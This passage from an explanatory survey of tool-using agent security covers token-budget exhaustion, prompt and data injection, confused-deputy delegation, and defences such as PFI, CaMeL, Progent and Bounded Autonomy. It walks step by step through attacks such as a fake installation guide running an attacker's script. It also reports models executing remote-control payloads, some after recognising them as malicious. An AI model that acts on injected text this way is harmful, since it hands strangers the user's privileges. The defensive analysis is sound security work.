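The host can also shrink the context by dropping old tool results, which saves the cost of processing them again, whether or not an attacker wrote them. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) found that hiding older results halved the cost of software-engineering agents compared with keeping everything. The agents solved about as many problems as agents that used a language model to summarise their history. These were ordinary tasks without an attacker.

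Zhang and colleagues got a much worse result from deletion. They compared three policies on two model providers: keeping all earlier results, deleting them and leaving markers that recorded only where they came from, and using fixed rules to compress them into short lists of facts. Keeping everything raised the average cost by 21% to 36% over the other two. But on tasks where every step returned a record needed later, only 2 of 12 tasks succeeded with deletion on each provider. With compression, 10 succeeded on one provider and 11 on the other.

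The two studies probably got different results because their tasks differed. A coding agent can reopen a file that has dropped out of its context, while these tasks were built so that the agent needed its earlier results. Compression by fixed rules avoids another model call, but someone has to know in advance which facts to keep, which is easier for order numbers than for a web page Ana has asked her assistant to read.

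### When a retry renews the budget

A cap prevents resource exhaustion only if it covers repeated runs as well as the calls within each run. Suppose an agent is limited to ten calls, which use 85,000 input tokens in total, and a surrounding program restarts it whenever its answer fails a check. Five attempts use 425,000 input tokens, although each stays within its limit. If the program doesn't limit restarts, total token use is unbounded. An attacker who can make the check fail, perhaps by returning malformed data, controls the number of restarts.

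Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, built a program that searches source code for this kind of mistake. It looks for repeated paths that reach a resource-intensive action, then checks whether a limit applies to the path itself. A cap on an inner agent's turns does not count if an outer loop can call that agent again. Of the 68 failures they confirmed by hand, 17 were unbounded retries, the most common pattern.

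Delegation can defeat a budget in a similar way. Khan gave three sub-agents a shared budget of 60 units, and each call used 23. All three checked the budget before any of them had recorded its usage, so all three made their calls and used 69 units in total. This happened in all 30 trials. Locking the counter while each sub-agent reserved its share prevented it in all 30. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) state the general rule that the budgets an agent gives its sub-agents must fit within its own. They report no violations of this rule in their delegation experiment.

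### Four safeguards in one host

Zhang and colleagues combined several limits and applied them just before the host sends a tool result back to the model. They call the retained results "persistent billable state". Their attacker controls one remote tool that the agent already uses. In the sessions for which they had prices, attacks cost up to $3.40, with a median of $0.72, while the most expensive harmless session cost $0.025.

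The paper's headline figure of 14,293 is less informative. It is a session's total input divided by the input of its first call, which was sometimes only a few tokens. Harmless sessions also had medians between 24 and 55 on this measure for five of the six model families, so it is not an amplification factor in the sense used so far.

The host applies four safeguards, each tested at three settings:

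| Safeguard | Strict | Moderate | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per session / per turn | 20,000 / 8,000 | 50,000 / 20,000 | 200,000 / 100,000 |
| Growth of the prompt between calls | 5,000 tokens, or 2 times the first prompt | 10,000 tokens, or 3 times | 50,000 tokens, or 10 times |
| Tool turns in a row / calls per turn / total calls | 3 / 2 / 10 | 5 / 3 / 15 | 10 / 5 / 30 |
| Cost at list prices | $0.05 | $0.10 | $0.50 |

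When the growth rule compares a prompt with the first one, it ignores increases below 2,000 tokens, because a short opening question would otherwise trigger it constantly.

The combination stopped all 41 recorded attacks at all three settings. Recorded attacks cannot adapt, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sequences, most of them designed to avoid triggering the growth rule. The other limits stopped those at a cost of at most $0.105 each. The cost could exceed the $0.10 cap by half a cent because this host checks the bill after a call instead of reserving money beforehand. In live tests, the combination intercepted 23 of 25 attacked sessions, and the provider's own size limit stopped the other two.

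Growth was the most useful signal. At the moderate setting, the growth rule interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. A plain ceiling of 20,000 tokens interrupted none and also stopped all six types of attack. However, it acted later, after 26% of the attack's cost, compared with 5% for a slightly adjusted growth rule. An operator who can tolerate that extra loss may not need a more elaborate rule. The harmless runs were short, though, averaging about three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's ordinary requests in OpenClaw use more than 60,000 tokens and would probably exceed the moderate session limit. Zhang and colleagues advise operators to set their own thresholds.

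The fixed limits disrupted long tasks much more. The moderate turn cap stopped all 60 long workflows. Zhang and colleagues then changed it to act only when the context was also growing abnormally. The new rule interrupted none of the 60, and the whole system still stopped every recorded attack. But they had used those same workflows to design the rule, and the ten-cent cap still cut off seven of the 60.

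They then tried releasing money in stages. Each task started with a limit of 10 cents, which rose to 13 and then 16 cents as the host verified that the task had reached certain milestones. The agent's own claims of progress did not count. On 24 new workflows, this policy completed 22, compared with 13 under a fixed ten-cent cap, and raised the average cost from 9.9 to 11.3 cents. Part of the gain must come from the larger budget, but the experiment had no fixed 16-cent cap to show how much. Caching also affected the results. The fixed cap completed 9 of 12 tasks when it ran second and could benefit from stored text, but only 4 of 12 when it ran first. Staged release interrupted honest work less often, but the workflows contained no attacks, so the test did not measure how much an attacker could gain by faking milestones.

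### Bounded Autonomy, step by step

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed a stricter system in which retries can never create new money. It works as follows.

Before the task starts, the host loads a fixed graph of subtasks, called nodes. For an airline customer, one node might cancel a booking and the next might issue the refund. Each node lists its allowed tools, the nodes that must come first and a test for completion. The agent can plan freely inside a node, but it can't add nodes or change their order. The host decides whether a node is finished by checking the airline's own records, ignoring any claim by the agent or a tool. It then issues a certificate that unlocks the next node and replaces the finished conversation with a short handoff containing only the facts still needed, so old tool output doesn't carry over.

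The host gives each node a token budget only once. It estimates normal demand from harmless training runs, compares it with the most tokens the node's first request could use, and sets the budget 2% above the larger figure. Restarting the agent, renaming the node or making a new plan does not give the node another budget.

Every model call then goes through a gateway inside the host. The gateway counts the input tokens, adds the maximum length of the answer, and reserves the total. After the call, it records how many tokens the model used and returns the rest of the reservation. It checks the result before releasing it.

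Reserving tokens before each call can block an oversized tool result. Suppose a node has 61,200 tokens in its budget, its first request contains 8,000, and the answer is limited to 16,000. The gateway reserves 24,000 tokens. The model writes only 1,000, so the call uses 9,000 and leaves 52,200. A malicious tool then returns 40,000 tokens. With the earlier 9,000, the next request would contain 49,000 tokens and need a reservation of 65,000. That exceeds the remaining budget, so the gateway refuses the request before the model reads the tool's result.

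The refusal interrupts the node, and the host may then try to recover it. The host rebuilds the context from verified records, leaves out suspicious content, and draws the budget for new calls from a separate recovery pool. The pool holds 10% of the task's total budget, is shared by all nodes, and cannot be refilled. A task may make at most three recovery attempts. If an earlier action might already have taken effect, the host must determine whether it did before allowing another attempt.

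### The bound and its assumptions

Let *H* be the total token budget for one task. At any moment, each token in it is in one of five places:

*H* = *S* + *P* + *A*<sub>node</sub> + *A*<sub>ordinary</sub> + *A*<sub>recovery</sub>

Here *S* is the number of tokens used by finished calls, and *P* is the number the gateway has reserved for calls that are in progress or have unknown results. The other three terms are the unspent tokens in active nodes, in the general pool and in the recovery pool. Transfers between these terms leave the sum unchanged, and no term can fall below zero, so total consumption cannot exceed the budget (*S* ≤ *H*), however often the agent fails or retries.

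The proof assumes that every model call passes through the gateway and that no two calls can reserve the same tokens. It also assumes that no call uses more tokens than it reserved, which requires the host to count the input correctly and the provider to enforce the output limit and report usage honestly. If a call exceeds its reservation, the host ends the task and the guarantee no longer holds for that run. Calls to reasoning models may exceed their reservations because, as Khan points out, some providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the output limit does not cover.

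The bound also applies to each task separately, so an attacker who can start a hundred tasks can use up to 100*H*. The host therefore still needs a limit per account or per day. Chen and colleagues chose *H* separately for each model and type of task and do not report the values, so it is hard to say how much money the guarantee would protect.

### Results on τ²-bench

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a collection of simulated customer-service jobs for airlines, shops, telephone companies and banks, plus a small set of mock tasks. The baseline agent had the same task graph, a limit of 100 steps and a deadline of 35 minutes, but none of the new budgets or checks.

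Without attacks, the defence added very little overhead overall. With a Qwen model, the defended and undefended agents both completed 76% of tasks, and the defence increased token use by 0.2%. With a DeepSeek model, it raised success from 83% to 86% and reduced token use by 1.4%. Results changed more in individual domains. On Qwen, for example, telecom tasks used 9.1% more tokens, and success on retail tasks fell from 69% to 64%, or about two of 39 tasks.

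The next table gives the results for Qwen at the highest intensity of each attack. The first attack added 512 KiB of repetitive text to one tool result. The second inserted up to four messages of 128 KiB each into the context, and the third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors.

| Attack | Baseline tokens | Defended tokens | Reduction | Baseline success | Defended success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
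| Oversized output | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | – | 3 points lower |
| Persistent context | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% | 43% |
| Error loops | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% | 48% |

The defended agent used between about 201,000 and 219,000 tokens, however large the oversized output was. Against persistent context, it saved fewer tokens and its success rate fell by 14 percentage points, or about 18 tasks, so an attacker who wanted to stop the agent from working would have done better against the defended version.

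The weaker savings partly reflect weaker attacks. Four inserted messages contain as much text as one 512 KiB result, but they added only about 95,000 tokens to the baseline's use, while the single result added 733,000. Messages that arrive late add fewer tokens, and the four may not all have stayed in the context. In the error test, four short false errors could hardly produce a long loop, and the baseline's use rose by only 22%. The test therefore provides little evidence about the endless retries that the recovery pool is meant to prevent.

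DeepSeek showed the same pattern. The defence reduced token use by about 74% with the largest outputs, 14% with persistent context and 8% with error loops. Its success rate was lower than the baseline's at the highest intensity of each attack.

Recovery turned out to be essential. These figures for Qwen cover all intensities:

| Attack | Interrupted nodes recovered | Recovery pool used | Task success without recovery | Task success with recovery |
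|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistent context | 77% | 39% | 21% | 58% |
| Oversized output | 81% | 19% | 23% | 64% |
| Error loops | 59% | 32% | 31% | 55% |

With the budgets alone, the agent failed at least two thirds of its tasks under every attack. The budgets protected the operator's money by stopping the work, so the attacker achieved an ordinary denial of service instead of an economic one. Recovery repaired much of this damage, and its average use of the pool never exceeded 39%.

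### How much the extra machinery adds

The main gap in the evidence is that neither the main experiments nor the appendices compare the full system with a plain limit on the size of tool results. The gateway includes such a limit, so the 76.9% reduction could come largely from that one control. In the paper's tests, the undefended baseline used 285,500 tokens with a 64 KiB payload, the smallest tested. If a simple host had cut every result to roughly that size, the largest attack would probably have used about the same number of tokens, which is 69% less than 912,800. A lower limit might have reduced token use further.

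The budgets' calibration is also hard to reconstruct. The host scores each training task by how far it exceeded the estimate, counts a failed task as infinitely far, and bases the budget on a score near the top. With the published settings, the mock domain would need the fourth-lowest score but has only three. Banking has 58 training tasks, and more than one failure among them would make the budget infinite, but the baseline completed only 45% of the banking tasks in the test. Chen and colleagues report results for both domains without explaining how they obtained a finite budget.

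Even so, no sequence of failures can renew the one-time budgets or the shared recovery pool, which solves a problem that a size limit does not. This accounting could be useful without the rest of the system. A host could give Ana's assistant a total budget, reserve part of it before each call and count every retry against it, without using a task graph.

The complete design suits a narrower setting, because someone must write the task graph in advance, define the tools and completion test for every node, and give the host trusted access to the records that prove completion. An airline can do this for refunds, which follow the same steps thousands of times. When Ana asks her assistant to find an installation guide and follow it, the steps aren't known until the assistant has read the guide.

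## How does an outsider's text gain the user's privileges?

A token budget doesn't restrict which actions an agent takes within it. A shell command of a few dozen tokens can delete Ana's files or give a stranger control of her laptop. The stranger doesn't need an account on the laptop if he can write text that her assistant reads.

### Why reading is enough

Ordinary software separates reading text from acting on it. A message displayed in Ana's mail program can't open a terminal, because the program never passes message text to a shell.

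An agent removes that separation, because any text in its context can influence the next tool call. The sender of an email therefore has some chance of influencing how the agent uses any of its tools. Kim and colleagues add that it is hard to tell how much a particular sentence influenced a call. Measuring this usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services do not offer.

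Each new tool adds more routes for an attack. If the assistant reads three untrusted sources (email, web pages and shared files) and has four sensitive tools (a shell, outgoing mail, file deletion and payments), there are twelve routes from a stranger's text to a sensitive action. A fifth sensitive tool would add three more. When Ana asks the assistant to send a colleague a news summary, it may need only the route from a web page to outgoing mail. Least privilege, a rule that Xu and colleagues trace to Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 work, would close the other eleven during that request, whereas an agent with all of Ana's rights leaves them open.

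### Prompt injection and data injection

Kim and colleagues divide these attacks by what the attacker writes and what the text changes.

| Attack | What the attacker writes | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Instructions to the agent | The agent's next action | A news page gets the agent to delete files when the user only wanted a summary |
| Data injection through unsafe data flow | False or harmful content | The content of an action the user requested | The agent emails a colleague a news summary that contains a phishing link |
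| Data injection through unsafe control flow | Content that the user has asked the agent to act on | The agent's next action | The agent follows an installation guide from a fake repository |

Prompt injection has been compared to code injection, in which an attacker places code in a program's memory and gets the program to run it. Processors and operating systems can prevent this by marking areas of memory as data that the program may not execute. A language model has no equivalent marking, because instructions and data both reach it as tokens in one context.

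Data injection resembles a data-only attack, in which the attacker adds no code but corrupts a value the program already uses, such as a variable recording whether someone is an administrator. The program's own code then does the wrong thing. A data-only attack needs an existing bug, and engineers can trace how data moves through the program because the code determines its path. Data injection needs no such bug because agents are designed to act on text they retrieve, and an agent decides at run time how to use that text rather than following a path set by code.

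Prompt injection and unsafe data flow can overlap. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a smart-home agent whose owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker added text to the message that got the agent to use the attacker's ID instead. The agent kept to the order of tool calls it had fixed before reading the message, but it still gave the attacker access. Ji and colleagues class this as prompt injection because the added text contained instructions, but its effect was an unsafe data flow, since only the ID changed.

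Kim and colleagues measured both kinds of attack on undefended agents in two test collections. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking and travel planning, while AgentBench OS consists of shell tasks. The table gives the percentage of attack attempts that succeeded.

| Model | AgentDojo, prompt injection | AgentDojo, data injection | AgentBench OS, prompt injection | AgentBench OS, data injection |
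|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.4% | 45.4% | 57.9% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.4% | 52.6% | 42.1% | 89.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.8% | 38.1% | 38.3% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.8% | 34.0% | 36.1% | 78.9% |

Data injection succeeded more often than prompt injection in every case, but success was measured differently. A prompt injection counted only if the agent completed the attacker's task, whereas a data injection counted as soon as the attacker's data entered a privileged operation. Kim and colleagues also wrote the data injection attacks themselves and changed 10 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks to rely on untrusted data, such as customer reviews.

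The models date from 2024, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo probably still matters, because learning to ignore instructions in a web page does not protect a model when the page contains only false information.

### The installation guide, step by step

As an example of unsafe control flow, Kim and colleagues describe a request like Ana's to find a program's installation guide and follow it. If the guide is fake, the attack on her assistant works as follows.

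1. Ana's request enters the context. She has authorised an installation but has not said which website to trust.
2. The model calls the web search tool with the program's name.
3. The search returns a README file, the introductory document of a software project, from a repository that imitates the real one. The framework adds the file to the context. The attacker's text can now influence the model, but it is still only a search result.
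4. The model adopts the commands in the file as the next steps of Ana's task. Authority passes to the attacker at this step, because his text now determines what the assistant will do with Ana's rights.
5. The model outputs a shell call with the first command. The host confirms that the assistant may use the shell and runs the command under Ana's account. The command downloads a script and starts it.
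6. The script installs the attacker's program, which no longer needs the model. The assistant tells Ana that the installation is complete.

Anyone who opened the page could read every line of the guide, because the attacker did not have to hide an instruction to the agent. The guide's commands could look just like those in an honest one, since many honest guides also have readers download and run a script. A filter for hidden text, or for instructions that conflict with Ana's request, would find nothing. The host would have made the same permission checks and reached the same decisions if the search had returned the real repository.

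Kim and colleagues concede that Ana's request is ambiguous and unsafe, but argue that users can't foresee every such outcome and prevent it through careful wording. Ana could have named the official website, but only if she knew it.

Taking away the assistant's access to email and payments would reduce the damage it could do, but an assistant that installs programs still needs to run installation commands. The host also has to check where those commands came from, which is why Kim and colleagues' defence, Prompt Flow Integrity, tracks the source of each piece of text.

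### Getting another agent to act

An attacker can also reach a tool through an agent that doesn't have access to it. In another demonstration by Ji and colleagues, a user installs a web browser application that comes with its own search agent. This agent can't control the locks in the house, but a separate smart-lock agent can. The search agent's developer has given it a malicious system prompt that the user can't see. Whenever the user searches for something, the search agent also asks the other agents to unlock the front door, and the smart-lock agent does so.

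Ji and colleagues found that an instruction injected into a web page could make even a non-malicious search agent send the same request. They reproduced the attacks in other multi-agent frameworks, including one where agents message each other directly instead of broadcasting to everyone. These proofs of concept did not include success rates, so they show only that the attacks are possible.

Android phones had a similar problem. An app without permission to read the location could get the location through the settings app, which had permission. Two apps could also collude by combining their permissions, for example when one could read email credentials and the other had internet access. Agents with separate tools create the same opportunities, but a request in plain language may be enough to exploit them.

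Delegation can also remove a restriction that the user set. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that a user has authorised only to summarise invoices. One message requests a payment, and the agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that its task was read-only. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment goes through.

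### *The Dark Side of LLMs*

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the source of a malicious request affects a model's response. It covers 18 models available in July 2025, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and several open-model developers. Each agent ran on a virtual machine with an ordinary user's rights. An attack counted as successful if the agent installed and ran a program that gave the attacker remote control.

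The request reached the agent in one of three ways: a malicious user typed it in, the agent found it in a document while answering an innocent user's question, or one agent found it in a document and passed it to a second agent with terminal access.

| Source of the request | Models that complied at least once | Combinations of model and prompt that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| User | 17 of 18 (94.4%) | about 74% |
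| Retrieved document | 15 of 18 (83.3%) | about 58% |
| Peer agent | 18 of 18 (100%) | about 81% |

The middle column contains the paper's headline figures. Lupinacci and colleagues ran each of six prompts up to three times and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. Claude 4 Sonnet therefore counts as vulnerable to direct requests, although five of the six prompts failed. The last column, calculated from their results for each prompt, gives a better idea of how often the attacks worked. Even these figures may overstate the chance that a single attempt succeeds, because each prompt had up to three runs.

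A peer agent had the largest effect on models that otherwise tended to refuse. Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 complied with 6 of 24 direct prompts and 2 of 24 prompts in documents, but with 18 of 24 prompts that came through a peer. The other 14 models complied with 88% of direct prompts and 83% of those that came through a peer.

Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models trust other agents too much and treat having a tool as permission to use it. In the direct test, five models recognised the request as malicious but carried it out anyway. However, the experiment does not isolate trust between agents. The second agent's system prompt told it that other agents would invoke it to complete operations, so running the command looked like its job. It also received the bare command, without the pressuring language that might have made a model suspicious. In the document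 test, the system prompt mentioned that documents might contain "commands to complete a specific operation", which may have made the models more willing to obey.

The document results also depend on the agent finding the malicious text. To make this likely, Lupinacci and colleagues placed that text in the same passage as useful information. A real attacker would have to get a document into the agent's sources and then wait for a user to ask about the document's subject.

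Users would often have noticed nothing wrong, because they still received a correct answer in about nine out of ten successful attacks through documents or peers.

A tool with a narrow purpose can still give an agent broad rights. A smaller test with three of the models replaced the general terminal tool with narrower ones. With a tool meant only for network diagnostics, the direct and document attacks still worked because the tool passed any extra text on to the shell. The peer attack failed because the second agent used only the network address and dropped the rest. With a file-search tool whose normal options include running other programs, all three attacks succeeded on all three models.

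Newer models still have the problem with delegation. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that six coding agents were much more likely to carry out malicious instructions from a file when a second agent received the instructions labelled as the user's request.

### Is it privilege escalation?

In all of these attacks, the agent uses rights it already has. In the installation example, no account on Ana's laptop gains a new right. This differs from privilege escalation on a Unix system, where, as Ji and colleagues explain, a user exploits a bug to reach another user's resources or gain full control of the machine.

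However, the attack lets someone who could previously only publish a web page run commands as Ana. Kim and colleagues call this "privilege escalation", which accurately describes what the attacker gains. The term can mislead an investigator into looking for a change in the agent's permissions, which stay the same.

The attacker gains the user's privileges by making the agent a "confused deputy", a term that Xu and colleagues trace to Hardy (1988). *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this concept the clearest way to understand authorisation failures in agents, but notes three differences from the classic case. A model's decisions depend on its prompt and partly on chance. Authority passes through several people, agents and services. The attacker's request arrives inside a document, email or tool result, whereas a classic deputy receives an explicit call.

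The term fits best when a stranger's email gets the assistant to forward Ana's files. The host could check whose request the assistant is serving and identify it as the stranger's. The fake guide is a harder case because Ana did ask for the installation. Her assistant is acting on her request but using wrong information, so the same check would not stop it.

Researchers also define these terms differently. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the confused deputy and privilege escalation as separate threats. It describes the confused deputy as a case where "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended", and privilege escalation as injected content leading an agent to acquire or use permissions beyond those its task requires. Forwarding Ana's files during an unrelated task could count as both. He and colleagues use "instruction privilege" to mean how much weight a model should give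 to text according to its label, such as system prompt, user request or tool result. Text can gain this kind of privilege without any change in the agent's permissions.

Two other definitions lead to opposite results. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits the confused deputy to cases where the agent uses its own permission to get something the user is not allowed to access. For example, an employee who is not allowed to open the personnel database asks the company's agent for everyone's salary and receives it. Ana's fake guide would not qualify, because she is allowed to run every command in it.

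Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action beyond the minimum needed to fulfil the user's intent. This definition covers the fake guide, because Ana did not need the attacker's program. Read literally, it does not cover the salary request, because reading the database is what the employee wanted. The definition also assumes that someone knows the minimum set of actions, which Ji and colleagues acknowledge is often not known in advance.

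The definition affects what a framework has to check. If it checked only the user's permissions, it would refuse the salary request but follow the fake guide. If it checked only whether each action served the user's intent, it would disclose the salaries, and it would reject the fake guide only if it could detect that the repository was not the real one.

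## Can a framework block privilege escalation?

To stop the fake installation guide, a framework has to treat it differently from text that Ana trusts. Prompt Flow Integrity (PFI), the defence that Kim and colleagues built, does this by keeping text from untrusted sources, whatever its wording, away from the model that can use Ana's tools.

### Two agents and a table of identifiers

PFI splits the assistant into a trusted agent and an untrusted one. The trusted agent receives Ana's request, plans the task and can call every tool with her rights. The untrusted agent reads text that an attacker may have written. By default it has no tools, sees only that text and the format its answer should take, and starts each query with an empty context. Developers can give it tools that expose nothing private, such as web search or a shell confined to public files. PFI enforces this restriction with access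 tokens, the credentials that services such as Google Drive already use to limit which files a program can open. Injected text might get the untrusted agent to request a private file, but the file service would reject the request.

Each tool result gets its label from its source, such as the sender of an email, the owner of a file or the address of a web page. Every result is untrusted unless the tool's developer or the user decides otherwise, and users can choose to trust a source once, always or never. In their experiments, Kim and colleagues trusted company email addresses, private files, a few news sites and every web address ending in .gov or .edu.

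When an untrusted result arrives, the host stores it in a table and gives the trusted agent only an identifier, such as #DATA0. The trusted agent can put the identifier in a tool call, and the host substitutes the real text just before the tool runs. The trusted agent can also ask the untrusted agent for a detail from the text, such as the date of a conference, and it receives another identifier in place of the answer. The assistant can therefore email the date to a colleague without the trusted agent ever reading it.

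When a task requires the trusted agent to follow the text itself, the agent can request an answer in the form of instructions, but the host asks the user before passing them on. The host also raises an alert when an identifier appears in the final answer or in a call to a tool that the untrusted agent may not use. This second rule covers the news summary with a phishing link. Each alert shows the text, its source and its intended use. Both rules are deterministic, so they don't rely on a model to detect malicious text.

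### The installation guide under PFI

With PFI, Ana's request to find the guide and install the program would go as follows.

1. The request enters the trusted agent's context, and the trusted agent calls the web search tool.
2. The search returns the README file from the fake repository. The repository is not on the trusted list, so the host stores the file and adds only #DATA0 to the trusted agent's context.
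3. The trusted agent needs the installation commands. It sends the untrusted agent a query about #DATA0 and requests the answer as instructions.
4. The untrusted agent reads the file and extracts the commands. It can't run them with Ana's rights.
5. The host detects that outside text is about to become instructions and asks Ana whether she fully trusts it. The alert includes the commands and their source.
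6. If Ana refuses, the commands never reach the trusted agent. If she approves, the host adds them to its context as trusted text, and the agent can run them under her account.

In Kim and colleagues' version, the user refuses because she doesn't want to run an unknown script. But the real repository would have triggered the same alert. PFI interrupts the task just before the attacker would gain authority, and Ana then has to know which repository is genuine.

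### What the evaluation measured

Kim and colleagues tested PFI with the same four 2024 models and two collections of tasks they had used in their attacks on undefended agents. They wrote 14 of the 19 shell tasks in AgentBench OS. Their secure utility rate is the percentage of tasks that the agent completes while the attacks fail. The attacked task rate is the percentage of tasks on which an attack succeeds, whether or not the agent completes the task. An attack counts as a failure if the host warns the user.

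With PFI, the attacked task rate fell to zero for every model, from ordinary-agent averages of 58% on AgentDojo and 97% on AgentBench OS. The average secure utility rate across the four models rose from 27.84% to 55.67% on AgentDojo. For AgentBench OS, the paper's introduction gives a rise from 2.63% to 67.79%, but 67.79% is probably a typo because the detailed results average 65.79%.

PFI also completed fewer tasks. In completion rates that ignore security, the ordinary agent completed 72.7% of AgentDojo tasks and 82.9% of shell tasks, about 17 percentage points more than PFI in each case. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that only the ordinary agent completed. In 55% of them, the trusted agent misused identifiers, and in another 21% it wrote a poor query for the untrusted agent. Only 6% of the failures came from handling trusted data. Models trained to work with identifiers might avoid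 many of these mistakes.

The second agent also makes the system more expensive to run, because it increases token use. The average rose from 5,731 to 10,923 tokens on AgentDojo and from 3,308 to 11,709 on the shell tasks, where the trusted agent often kept issuing commands after a failed query. Any token budget would have to allow for this increase, which occurs even without an attacker.

Kim and colleagues compared PFI with two earlier designs. IsolateGPT has a central planner and a separate agent for each application, such as email or cloud storage, and warns the user when one application makes an unplanned call to another. f-secure LLM hides untrusted text behind references, as PFI does, but its planner can never act on that text. The table shows the results with GPT-4o.

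| Design | Secure utility, AgentDojo | Secure utility, AgentBench OS | Tasks attacked, AgentDojo | Alerts per AgentDojo task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.4% | 0% | 81.4% | 0 |
| IsolateGPT | about 10% | about 10% | 72.2% | 0.04 |
| f-secure LLM | 40.2% | 10.5% | – | – |
| PFI | 61.9% | 68.4% | 0% | 1.49 |

IsolateGPT rarely interrupted the user, but it missed most attacks. An injected email could still make the agent misuse the email tools, because that crossed no boundary between applications, and a malicious result could influence the planner. f-secure LLM blocked prompt injection but let false data into tool calls. It also could not have followed a legitimate installation guide. Kim and colleagues reimplemented both systems, and their version of f-secure LLM was PFI with some features turned off. The comparison is therefore better evidence about the designs than about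 the original software.

### What a zero rate covers

The zero depends partly on how users answer the alerts. The security score treats every warning as a chance for the user to refuse, but honest tasks also trigger warnings and presumably finish only if the user approves. The secure utility rate therefore seems to assume a user who approves every honest request and rejects every malicious one. Kim and colleagues also report no false alarms, but they count an alarm as false only if the data was trusted or the operation was unprivileged, so a warning about an honest guide from an unlisted website counts as correct.

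Someone who approved everything would still be partly protected. Instructions hidden in a news article would usually stay behind an identifier, because a trusted agent that only needs a summary has no reason to request instructions. But the phishing link in the summary and the commands in the fake guide would get through.

The labels matter even more, because text from a trusted source enters the trusted agent's context unchanged and without an alert. An attacker who took over a colleague's mailbox or could add text to a page with a .edu address could bypass the mechanism. A shorter list of trusted sources would reduce this risk but increase the number of alerts. Kim and colleagues chose their list partly to include both trusted and untrusted data in the tests, so it is little evidence of how well Ana would maintain hers.

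The tests used fixed attacks that did not adapt to PFI. This matters less for PFI than it would for a filter, since rewording an email doesn't change its sender. An adaptive attacker would more likely try to get their text in through a trusted source or make the alert look harmless. Because PFI does not cover denial of service or supply-chain attacks, a web page could still make the untrusted agent do resource-intensive work, and a malicious tool developer could label their own output as trusted.

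### CaMeL: a plan that outside text cannot extend

CaMeL, another design from 2025, also uses two models but sets the plan earlier. As Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, a privileged model reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, then writes a Python program containing the tool calls. A quarantined model processes untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks which values depend on which sources, and checks each tool call against a security policy.

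This separates control flow, which is the choice and order of tool calls, from data flow, which is the movement of values between them. If the program already says "if the hotel is full, email Ana, otherwise book it", a false web page can affect which branch runs but can't add a payment to a stranger. The policy covers the values, for example by preventing the program from emailing private data to someone who isn't allowed to read it.

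A fixed program, like a fixed task graph, works poorly for Ana's installation request. The privileged model could write a program that passes the shell whatever commands the quarantined model extracts. The attacker's commands would then run without any change to the program, and only a policy on the shell could stop them.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent separately does not protect a group of agents. They asked three CaMeL agents to summarise job applicants' details for a colleague on Slack. An attacker had placed an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data, but the coordinating agent then included it in a message to the notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the details to an outside address.

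The multi-CaMeL extension sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool result, and the receiving agent gets tool results as variables that its privileged model can't read. This prevents data from being treated as instructions when one agent delegates to another, which is the danger in delegation, but both agents have to use the same design.

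### Progent: rules for every tool call

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) puts a check between the agent and its tools without changing the agent's loop. Each rule specifies a tool and conditions on its arguments. For example, a rule can allow Slack messages only to Alice. The host blocks any call that no rule allows.

Before it has seen any outside text, a language model uses the user's request to write a policy, which is a set of rules for which calls the agent may make. As results arrive, the model can propose changes. A solver, which is a program that checks logical formulas, compares each proposed policy with the current one. The host accepts the new policy automatically only if it allows no call that the current one forbids. Any change that would allow a new call needs approval, either from a person or under a setting chosen beforehand.

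With GPT-4o, Progent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0% while keeping task completion about the same. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. These tests automatically approved every expansion of permissions to imitate a careless user, so the rates were low because the model writing the rules seldom proposed allowing the calls the attacker wanted, not because of the guarantee about shrinking permissions. The initial rules alone, with no updates, reduced the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%.

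When people reviewed the rules, the rate fell to zero, but the experiment assumed that reviewers had strong security awareness and would reject a malicious address. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions the task needs. The fake guide would work if Ana's initial rules allowed any shell command. Otherwise, the rules would have to be expanded to allow its commands, and somebody would again have to decide whether to trust the guide.

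### Security and lost utility side by side

Fixed attacks can make a weak defence look strong. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to rewrite injections over six rounds, based only on how often each version succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, let 28.0% of the adapted attacks through. Against Progent, 7.7% of adapted attacks succeeded, compared with 52.4% against an undefended agent. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the five models.

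*SecureClaw* (2026) compared Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 attacks and 97 harmless tasks. The paper presents a rival system and tested adapted versions of both, so its figures may not show either at its best. The next table combines the results. For PFI, it gives the percentage of tasks on which any attack succeeded, and for the other systems, the percentage of individual attack attempts that succeeded.

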